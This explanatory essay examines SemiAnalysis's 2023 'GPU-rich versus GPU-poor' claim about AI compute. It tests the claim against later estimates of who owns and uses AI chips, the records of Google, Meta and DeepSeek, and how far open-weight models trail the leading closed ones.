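# GPU-rich and GPU-poor: SemiAnalysis's claim about who can compete in AI

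## What the 2023 post claimed

"GPU-rich" AI developers have plenty of computing power, and "GPU-poor" ones have little. Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball introduced the terms on 28 August 2023 in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, a post in the newsletter SemiAnalysis. They put a handful of companies in the rich group and almost everyone else in the poor one, and wrote that what the poor group could do commercially mostly didn't matter. The terms soon became common in arguments about who can build advanced AI and what smaller developers should work on.

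SemiAnalysis describes itself as an independent research and analysis firm for the semiconductor and AI industries. Patel founded it and built it up from a one-man blog. Much of its reputation rests on estimating chip production figures that manufacturers keep secret. Patel explained the method in November 2023 on *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. He said Google would not disclose how many AI chips it was making, so he looked at which suppliers were building parts for them and in what quantity.

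### Chips, models and the shortage of 2023

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI developers use. The main ones it sold them in 2023 were the A100 and the newer H100. Quartz put the H100's price at $40,000. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). "Compute" means the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models.

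A model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in tokens, which are roughly words. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word across much of the internet's text. GeekWire's glossary of AI terms calls this the expensive part. Fine-tuning is cheaper training afterwards that adapts the model to a task or style. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them, although in 2023 most people said "open source".

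The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Patel used a common approximation in the interview:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest version of its open-weight model Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That works out to about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute.

Many startups had already run into the divide that Patel and Nishball named. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, demand for GPUs far exceeded supply. A New York Times report that Deccan Herald reprinted in August 2023 described waiting lists of almost a year at cloud companies. Eric Jonas, who had left the University of Chicago to start a drug discovery company, needed only 64 GPUs for six hours at a time and was asking friends at trading firms for spare ones. Two founders who announced they had secured 512 H100s to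 rent out received hundreds of messages. Meanwhile, Inflection AI, a young company in Palo Alto, had acquired 22,000 H100s. Even Microsoft was rationing GPUs internally, according to *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, while Google Cloud, with its TPUs, said it could meet nearly all its customers' demand.

### The "No Moat" memo

In May 2023, less than four months earlier, the same newsletter had published a nearly opposite forecast. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reproduced a leaked internal Google document, whose author Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, a business advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, and that open models would overtake both unless the companies changed course.

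His evidence came from the weeks after Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. Volunteers got it running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, and then at a practical speed on a laptop, and they fine-tuned it into chatbots for a few hundred dollars. Much of this relied on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In a table of parameters with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, ordinary fine-tuning may change all of the roughly 67 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin tables, one 8,192 by 4 and the other 4 by 8,192, and adds their product to the original. The two thin tables hold 65,536 numbers, about a thousandth as many.

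Sernau thought that such cheap improvements would accumulate, since anyone could add one for around $100 and others could build on it. He expected a small model that improved every few days to eventually beat a very large one that its owner could seldom afford to retrain. He pointed to Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley that cost $100 to train. In more than half of comparisons, users either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. He also conceded that another headline result relied on a suspect method, in which GPT-4 graded the answers of a model called Vicuna.

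Patel and Ahmad wrote above the memo that they disagreed with it, and the August post shows why. Sernau thought that people fine-tuning small models on modest hardware were the future of the field. Patel and Nishball thought most of this work wasted talent, because they believed the tests that showed small models catching up rewarded style more than accuracy or usefulness.

### Who counted as rich and who as poor

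Patel and Nishball wrote that access to compute "is a bimodal distribution", meaning it has two peaks with little in between. A few firms had more than 20,000 A100 or H100 GPUs, and a single researcher there could use hundreds or thousands of them for a side project. They named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Elon Musk's X, and predicted that several of these, along with multiple Chinese firms, would pass 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2024. They said Google had the most compute because of its TPUs, and the post's title came from their forecast that Google would soon far exceed the compute behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

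The GPU-poor group included startups and open-source researchers generally, as well as European startups and government-backed supercomputers such as Jules Verne, which the post called completely uncompetitive. More surprisingly, it included Hugging Face, which hosts open models and ranks them on public leaderboards; Databricks, a data company that had just bought the model developer MosaicML for $1.3 billion; and Together, which sells computing services for open models. Patel and Nishball suggested that these well-known companies might be the most GPU-poor of all, even though they had thousands of H100s on the way.

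That makes little sense as a count of chips, since a hobbyist has fewer. It makes sense only because the post mixes three measures: a firm's total GPUs, its GPUs per researcher, and its GPUs relative to its ambitions or to what its customers want. A firm can do well on one measure and badly on another, as two invented companies show.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 24,000 | 3,000 |
| Researchers | 1,200 | 30 |
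| GPUs per researcher | 20 | 100 |
| GPUs needed for its plans and customers | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of that need it can meet | 120% | 25% |

Firm A meets the threshold of 20,000 GPUs and can serve all its customers, but it has only a fifth as many GPUs per researcher as Firm B, which has to turn most of its customers away. Patel and Nishball felt able to estimate how many GPUs the Chinese firms had in total, but did not know how many they had per researcher.

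Patel later loosened the definition further. In the Latent Space interview he spoke of "a relative totem pole" and said that everyone was GPU-poor, because developers would always want a bigger system than the one they had. A totem pole has many levels, which is hard to reconcile with a distribution that has two peaks. He also estimated that about 7,000 H100s, perhaps fewer, running for three months would be enough to beat GPT-4, and that around ten companies had or would soon have that many in one data centre. A firm with 7,000 H100s falls well below the post's threshold, but by his estimate it could match the best model on the market in 2023. OpenAI, however, had trained that model in 2022 and was already working on others.

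### The argument in four steps

Patel and Nishball wrote what they themselves called a rant, and did not lay out their reasoning in order. It comes to this:

1. Access to compute splits in two, with a few very rich firms and a large remainder that has far less.
2. More compute brings better models, and it also attracts better researchers.
3. The work typical of the GPU-poor, such as fine-tuning small models for leaderboards, does not help.
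4. So the GPU-poor cannot compete at the frontier, that is, with the developers of the most capable models.

The post supported its claim about better models mainly with history. It said that Google's Meena was briefly the best language model in the world in 2020. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-3, with more than 65 times the parameters and more than 60 times the tokens. Multiplying the two gives roughly the 4,000-fold increase in FLOP that the post reports. GPT-3 performed far better, but this single example cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better data or methods.

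SemiAnalysis's evidence about researchers was closer to gossip, though it seemed to come from well-placed sources. It reported that top researchers in the San Francisco area were bragging about how many GPUs they had or would soon have, and that these numbers were influencing where they chose to work. It also said Meta was using its H100 stock as a recruiting tactic. If this is right, companies with more chips also attract the people who know how to use them well, which increases their advantage.

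The post criticizes the habits of the GPU-poor in more technical detail. It describes researchers spending long hours fine-tuning models on GPUs with too little memory. They used the outputs of larger models to train smaller ones for leaderboards, without the much larger and better datasets that small models need to improve in real use. They also compressed models by storing each parameter with fewer bits, so much that quality fell. These were choices that a shortage of GPUs did not force, which matters to the argument because it means the GPU-poor could choose better.

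Patel and Nishball argued that Hugging Face and Together lacked the money to compete commercially. Between them, the companies had raised a few hundred million dollars. At $40,000 each, 20,000 H100s would cost $800 million, before the cost of buildings and electricity. Patel and Nishball expected that neither company could train even a model one generation behind the frontier, which each company would need as a base for customers' fine-tuning. Nvidia, which supplied almost all of the two companies' compute, was also selling a competing service with several times as many GPUs.

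But the conclusion was conditional. SemiAnalysis thought Databricks might catch up if it multiplied its spending on hardware. It said Europe was falling behind partly because it was "choosing to stay GPU-poor". It hoped open-source developers would move to a short list of better problems, and said that "otherwise" they had no way to compete with the commercial giants.

### What open developers should do instead

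Two items on that list concern a bottleneck in inference, which is moving a model's parameters from memory to the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. This has to happen for every token. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter requires moving 70 gigabytes per token, or 2,100 gigabytes a second at a comfortable reading speed of 30 tokens a second. Patel said a phone can move about 50 gigabytes a second.

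A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the chip reads less from memory, although the device must still have room for the whole model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. This spreads one reading of the large model's parameters over several tokens but requires extra arithmetic. Patel and Nishball complained that open developers mostly used dense models, which use every parameter for every token, because Meta had given them that design. They wanted people working on AI for phones and laptops to accept higher demands for memory space and arithmetic in exchange for moving less data between memory and the processor.

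They also asked for better evaluations of whether a model is useful in real work. They wanted open instruction data, which are example requests and answers that teach a model to follow directions, and clean pre-training datasets of more than 10 trillion tokens, at least five times what Meta had used for Llama 2.

A small group could help assemble such a dataset but would struggle to train a large model on it. Training a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed and efficiency Patel gave for the H100, a server with eight of them would need roughly 40 years. The company Together, which had 4,424 H100s by November 2023 according to Latent Space, could do it in about four weeks if it devoted all of them to the job. So the advice suited a company like Together much better than a researcher with one machine, even though the post counted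 both as poor.

Other items needed very little hardware. In the interview, Patel praised Medusa, a method in the same family as speculative decoding, which he thought Together had probably developed on a single eight-GPU server. He also stated his sympathies more plainly than he had in August, saying, "I want the open source to win." He still dismissed fine-tuning small existing models except for use on personal devices, because a business serving many customers at once could run larger models cheaply. His hosts disagreed and saw fine-tuning for particular customers and tasks as one of the best opportunities for companies with few GPUs.

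### Reception

Within a day of the post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on X that Google had got "that SemiAnalysis guy" to publish its "internal marketing/recruiting chart", according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google's New AI Crushes GPT-4*. The chart compared Google's coming supply of chips with OpenAI's. Patel replied that the data came from one of Google's suppliers and that SemiAnalysis had made the chart itself. A commenter on the forum Hacker News raised the more substantial objection that data and the training process matter as well as computing power, and that Google had yet to show that Gemini was better than GPT-4 at anything.

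People kept using the labels after the quarrel ended. The AI company Fal made "GPU-rich" and "GPU-poor" hats, which Latent Space called the most sought-after giveaway at its conference for AI engineers that autumn. By November the terms were appearing in business advice, sometimes without the original pessimism. In *Strategies for the GPU-Poor*, Rickard (2023) suggested running small models directly on users' devices. He thought GPU-poor startups might be better placed than their GPU-rich rivals within a few quarters, because hardware and software cycles could shift the advantage and a startup could still win on distribution, its means of reaching customers.

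## Who has the compute, and whether it brings the best models

Patel and Nishball's first two premises are that AI developers divide into those with a lot of compute and those with little, and that more compute brings better models. Testing these premises requires deciding what counts as having compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so ranking companies by the chips they own would class two of the strongest developers as GPU-poor. Oracle, which rents computing power to OpenAI, would count as GPU-rich although it develops no frontier models. The term "GPU-rich" is more useful if it means developers that can put a lot of compute into their own frontier models, whoever owns the chips. That definition is harder to apply, because companies reveal less about how they allocate chips than about what they buy.

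### Who owns the chips

The most detailed ownership figures come from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimated how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold or made for themselves, then divided them among owners using financial reports, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. It counts the different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. The conversion uses each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic and ignores differences in memory, so Epoch considers it more accurate for training than for other work.

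The five largest data-centre owners, often called hyperscalers, are all American: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimated that together they held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that was in its own TPUs. SemiAnalysis was therefore right to single out Google in 2023.

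Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any leading American hyperscaler. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to amount to the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

### Who uses them

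*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented it. These estimates come closer to what "GPU-rich" should mean. Epoch gives each range a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The last column divides the median by the 2023 post's threshold of 20,000 GPUs, all counted as H100s.

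| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Multiple of the 2023 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 87 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 79 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 60 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 50 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 31 |

DeepMind is Google's AI lab, and SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier models and other uses, such as serving cloud customers or choosing which posts and ads to show. DeepMind probably used about a third of the compute Google owned. OpenAI owns almost no compute but may well have used more than DeepMind.

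OpenAI's figures are firmer because it has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, allowing for newer chips that do more work per watt. This is a 17-fold increase in two years.

The 2023 threshold was soon out of date. Four months after the post, OpenAI had about five times the compute of 20,000 H100s. A developer that still had 20,000 H100s at the end of 2025 would have had about 1% of OpenAI's compute and 0.1% of all the AI compute that manufacturers had sold. The post also counted A100s, which are less than a third as fast as H100s, so some firms could have met the threshold with even less compute.

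Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), however, estimated that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The September medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller language-model developers, people running open-weight models, and AI for uses such as images, biology and robotics.

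### Two groups or one long slope

These numbers show enormous inequality, but not the two peaks that Patel and Nishball described. Among the five, the largest user had less than three times as much compute as the smallest. Establishing a split would require figures for hundreds of developers, with very few in the middle, and Epoch AI has no comparable estimates for those below the top five. The little evidence available suggests that some developers are in the middle. Patel estimated in 2023 that around ten companies would soon have enough chips to beat GPT-4, and organisations outside the top five still own or use a large share of the world's compute. Renting also blurs any boundary, because a company can be GPU-rich for just the three months it needs to train a model. This evidence fits a steep, continuous distribution better than two separate groups.

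The slope may be getting steeper. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI worked out what would happen if their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

They would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. These figures are illustrative, and Epoch doubts that such growth could last much beyond that point. Annual investment in AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Once the leading developers used most of the world's chips, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

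### Google and Gemini

If compute were enough to produce the best models, Google should have had them for most of the past three years. Patel and Nishball predicted that Google would exceed the compute used to pre-train GPT-4 by 5 times before the end of 2023 and could reach 20 times by the end of 2024. A repost of their text on another website has 100 times instead of 20, which suggests that SemiAnalysis lowered the number after publication.

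The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five times that is 10²⁶, and 20 times is 4 × 10²⁶. The post also estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both pre-trained in 2024, took possibly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 times GPT-4's total. The forecast of 20 times was therefore bold but close to what other developers managed, while 100 times would have been far too high. Google did not publish the training compute of its early Gemini models, so outsiders cannot be sure whether it hit either target.

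Better models took longer to arrive than the forecast implied. SemiAnalysis later dated Google's peak to November 2025, when it thought Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world. In August 2026, two days after Google replaced DeepMind's leadership, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), including Patel, wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of regaining the lead had "dropped to zero".

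Kan and colleagues complained mainly about how Google allocated its compute. Google was selling Anthropic more than 20% of the TPUs it would ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, and was renting out hundreds of thousands more, under long contracts that left DeepMind no way to get them back. They also blamed a slow and timid culture and the loss of many specialists in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Some of the researchers who left had raised billions of dollars for their own companies and were spending it on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Their leaving doesn't fit well with the idea that compute attracts the best people, since Google had the most compute.

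The forecast failed in less than three months. On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of AI tests, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that benchmarks models. Four weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a new version of the index and came second on coding agents, where Google had traditionally been weak, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI then released stronger models. Google's newest model was third overall on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

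The day after the Argon announcement, Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, covered a report that the model did worse in real use than on benchmarks. But SemiAnalysis's own new benchmark, GDPx, also placed Carbon a close second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to HelenTech's *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位。1 タスクあたりのコストは 16 ドル強*. Patel apologised publicly after Carbon's results came out. On 20 November SemiAnalysis posted a joke apology form with the "is" crossed out of its August headline, changing "Gemini is cooked" to "Gemini cooked".

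*给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026), from 凤凰网, the Chinese news site behind that account, also reports that training, Google's own users and cloud customers were all competing for TPUs, and that coding had received too few resources earlier in the year. But on 22 July, two weeks before SemiAnalysis's verdict, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told investors that the company was concentrating large amounts of compute on Gemini 4. According to the article, Google had also improved the training that follows pre-training. About 100,000 employees were using its coding tool every day. Engineers compared candidate models on their own work without knowing which was which, and developers turned the models' mistakes into new training tasks.

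Google changed its compute allocation and its training methods together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the recovery. The recovery does suggest that a company's total compute matters as well as its current allocation, because the company can reallocate it. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute and can move some of it to a new priority. SemiAnalysis was probably right that DeepMind had been short of chips, but wrong to treat the shortage as permanent.

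### Meta and Inflection

Meta is the clearer example of a company whose compute did not bring results. Patel and Nishball expected it to have the second-most H100s in the world and named it among the firms with the most compute per researcher. Two years later, Behemoth, the largest version of its Llama 4 model, failed. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) attributed the failure mostly to design and management.

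One suspected cause was chunked attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, and the computation it needs grows with roughly the square of the text's length. A text of 32,000 tokens has about 512 million pairs of tokens. Cutting it into four blocks of 8,000 reduces that to about 128 million, but the first token of each block then cannot refer to anything before it. Some of Behemoth's layers still covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues thought these were not enough, and that the model failed to keep track of reasoning that ran past the end of a block. They believed Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem.

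Behemoth was also a mixture of experts, a model whose parts, called experts, process different tokens. Meta's training method at first selected tokens for each expert, which kept all the experts equally busy. In training there was a large batch to select from, 128,000 tokens in Patel and colleagues' example, but a finished model writes one token at a time for each user, so there are far fewer to select from. Partway through training, Meta switched to selecting experts for each token, and the result was worse than if it had used that method from the start. It also changed its source of web data during the run and had trouble cleaning the new data. Meanwhile, researchers pursued competing ideas, and nobody had the authority to choose between them.

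More chips would not have fixed most of this. Yet Patel and colleagues named compute, along with talent, as one of Meta's two main shortcomings, and wrote that Meta was going "from GPU-poor to GPU-filthy-rich on a per researcher basis". Calling Meta GPU-poor is hard to reconcile with the 2023 post. Perhaps Meta's researchers had fallen behind, since the company was putting most of its investment into its existing business. But if analysts can relabel a GPU-rich company as GPU-poor after it fails, no failure can count against the idea that compute brings good models.

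Compute per researcher became part of Meta's pitch to recruits as Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI team in 2025. He said recruits wanted as few people as possible reporting to them "and the most GPUs". Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg says OpenAI and Anthropic researchers are flocking to Meta's AI* reports that he called having the most compute per researcher a strategic advantage in attracting the best people. This supports what SemiAnalysis had heard in 2023, but it is weak evidence of how much the chips mattered, because Patel and colleagues put the typical offer at $200 million over four years, and many people would move for the money alone.

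The new team's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and trailed two open-weight models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) were still optimistic. They expected Meta to have more compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year, and argued that a frontier model needs data, talent and compute. Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025 was only about a fifth larger than that of Meta's lab, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates, but Anthropic's models were far better. In November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI, which had used more compute than Anthropic a year earlier.

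Inflection, another firm on the 2023 list, had H100s but did not last as an independent competitor. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff.

A looser pattern supports the premise. The three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 also had the three highest-ranked models on that index in November 2026, although in a different order. But the influence runs in both directions. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 as customers bought its coding models, according to Epoch AI, and the company used the money to secure more chips.

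### Why developers still run short

Developers keep buying chips because final training runs are only one use for them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, which would mean roughly 870,000 H100e for each. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs for released models. More experiments might have helped Meta, which used some untested design choices in Llama 4.

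Reinforcement learning adds to the demand for compute. A model has to attempt each task many times, and every attempt uses compute for inference. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a task, it learns nothing from the attempts, so developers also use compute to find tasks of the right difficulty. Kan and colleagues considered reinforcement learning the most important way to improve models in 2026.

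Serving more customers leaves fewer chips for research. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Patel estimated that if Anthropic added $60 billion of annual revenue, it would need about $40 billion of computing power to serve those customers. At $10 billion a year to rent each gigawatt, that is four gigawatts for customers alone, more than twice what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

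Compute was scarce again that year. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30%. According to its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026), two of its researchers estimated that the number of tokens the world could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Patel argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier, because the same chip could now run a much better model. He said some AI developers were paying as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost about $1.40 an hour to run over five years.

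Anthropic was the most visibly affected by the shortage. It had signed fewer long contracts than OpenAI because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue grew too slowly, and Patel said it now had to use providers it would once have avoided. It rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Developers that signed contracts after prices rose paid more for the same chips than those that already had five-year contracts at the old prices.

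## Whether developers with less compute can keep up

Patel and Nishball's third premise is that the typical work of GPU-poor developers does not help them catch up. They mainly criticized Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, which they said tricked people into making models that were useless in practice. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied a few weeks later, in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, that the leaderboard mainly helped people find models. He had worked on it early on and warned readers that he was biased.

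Hugging Face hosted so many models that a good one from an unknown developer could go unnoticed, and small developers often couldn't afford to run the standard tests. The leaderboard's staff ran the tests for them and published the data. Users examined the data and reported models whose developers seemed to have trained them on the test answers. Lambert agreed that the tests covered only part of what makes a model useful, and that companies hurt themselves by boasting about a narrow lead. But he thought companies with some AI expertise knew this and did their own testing before choosing a model.

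Lambert also rejected the assumption that every AI company should pre-train general models. He argued that many medium-sized companies could succeed by fine-tuning open models for their customers. Buying few GPUs might even be safer, he thought, because most companies selling access to language models could be out of business before their GPU contracts ended. He wrote that open models depended mostly on Meta, not on Hugging Face and Together. This supports Patel and Nishball's case as much as it weakens it, because Meta was one of their GPU-rich firms, and fine-tuning was a good business only while someone with more compute gave away models.

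Investors valued Together at $3.3 billion in February 2025. That September, they valued Databricks at more than $100 billion and Mistral, a French developer of open models, at €11.7 billion. Hugging Face retired the disputed leaderboard in March 2025. None of these four companies makes frontier models, so Patel and Nishball were right about the technology but too pessimistic about the companies' business prospects.

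### DeepSeek

The hardest case for the 2023 argument is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. In its technical report on the open-weight model V3, DeepSeek (2024) described pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Only those 37 billion count towards the arithmetic:

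6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took more than six times as much compute to train as DeepSeek's V3. Yet V3, released 21 months later, scores higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (133 to 126).

All of V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure drew a great deal of attention in January 2025. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) compared using it to quoting the price of one part as the cost of a whole product.

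Much of V3's design matches the advice in the 2023 post. DeepSeek chose a mixture of experts. A dense model of the same size would have needed 18 times the training compute. DeepSeek's dataset had well over the 10 trillion tokens that Patel and Nishball had asked for. The company also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, which improved the model and can be reused for speculative decoding.

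DeepSeek also reduced the data that has to move through memory. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in a conversation, so the stored data grows with the text. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses both sets into one shorter list and reconstructs them when needed. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93%, which would shrink 30 gigabytes of stored data to about 2 gigabytes.

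DeepSeek also improved the balance of work between experts, which was a problem in Meta's Behemoth too. Developers usually penalise a model during training for overusing some experts, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bonus that affects only which experts the model selects. After each training step, it lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised the bonus of underused ones.

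DeepSeek was not GPU-poor by the 2023 definition. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, and by January 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation. They estimated that its servers had cost $1.6 billion.

These totals warrant caution. The article lists about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and mentions the rest mainly as orders for H20s, which do arithmetic at roughly 15% of the H100's speed. If DeepSeek already had 30,000 H20s, its total stock would be about 24,500 H100e. High-Flyer also used some of the chips for trading. Patel and colleagues were confident only that hardware spending was well above $500 million, a figure less than a third of their own estimate for servers.

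Even so, DeepSeek's 24,500 H100e put it above the threshold of 20,000 GPUs, and it had only about 150 employees. It promised unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs in its job advertisements, much like the use of GPUs for side projects that Patel and Nishball had associated with the GPU-rich. But DeepSeek had only about 6% as much compute as OpenAI. Its success is good evidence that a developer with so much less compute can come close to a leader, but weak evidence of what a developer with a few hundred GPUs can do.

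DeepSeek's next model, R1, did help small developers. R1 works through problems step by step before answering. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 examples, including R1's outputs, and they learned to reason in the same way. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. In its 2023 post, SemiAnalysis had complained that researchers were doing this badly, but it worked with better data.

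### How far behind open models are

SemiAnalysis returned to the question in August 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divided the history of language models into three eras, because a test that separates models in one era is too easy in the next. It chose benchmarks for each era, scaled the scores so that the best on each benchmark was 100, and averaged the results. It then measured how long open developers took to match the closed model that had started each era.

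| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | almost 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, updated version, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic (long tasks using software tools) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The time open developers took to catch up roughly halves from one era to the next, but three data points are weak evidence of a trend. The third also depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the model to match. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open developers took six months to match it. The leaders also kept releasing newer models as open ones caught up. OpenAI released o3 before DeepSeek matched o1-preview, and GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out.

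In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models were behind whichever model was leading at the time. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which that model would not have been clearly behind the frontier. The average lag was four months. It rises to six if the open model must have the higher estimated score, rather than just a plausible chance of being better. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so its figures do not show open models catching up. The two results are compatible because OpenAI and Anthropic released models much faster in the third era, together averaging about one every 51 days.

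Not all developers of open-weight models are GPU-poor, since Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published open models. A few of Epoch AI's estimates allow a more direct comparison. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 86 times as much. The Grok estimate is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, the difference is very large.

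The lag also varies with the skill and the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it four months behind closed models on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking skills. Yet Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten the leading American models on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, but trailed two of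 them on a test of exploiting flaws.

Developers can prepare for public benchmarks by training on similar tasks, and Epoch AI thinks open developers may do this more. In 2026, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and roughly eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are harder to train for. Cloutier and colleagues had the same problem with their tests, on which Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, even though they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

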